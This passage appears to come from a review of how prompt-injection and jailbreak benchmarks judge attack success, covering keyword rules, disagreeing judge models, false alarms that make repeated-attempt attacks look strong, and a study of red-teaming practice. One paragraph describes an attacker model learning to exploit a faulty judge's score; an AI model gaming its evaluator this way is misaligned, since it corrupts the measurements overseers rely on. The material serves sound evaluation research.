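AgentDojo needs no judge, because a program can check which tool the agent called. On SEP, Chen and colleagues counted a success only if nine verdicts from three judge models all agreed. This rule matched their own labels on all 1,024 answers they checked. The benchmark's official rule checks whether the answer contains a particular word, and it can match "cat" inside "indicate". It produced 67 false alarms on the same answers.

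Other judges do much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels on 6,642 answers from four chat models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

This result applies only to answers that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. That left out most plain refusals and other easy cases. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers among those flagged, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, the wrong way round for those counts. It also says there were fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the answers that the first judge counted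 as successful attacks were false alarms.

Judge errors matter most for attackers who make many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. Even a model that never gives a harmful answer can therefore appear vulnerable. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries many variants had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

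A faulty judge can also misdirect training. An attacker model that optimizes the judge's score may learn to exploit the judge, as in the cat example, and the defender then trains on attacks that do no harm.

Some harms involve no attacker. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming. They found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release, and that testing methods focused too little on users. Simulating a more persistent attacker would not necessarily expose these risks, because a vulnerable person can come to harm in an ordinary conversation.
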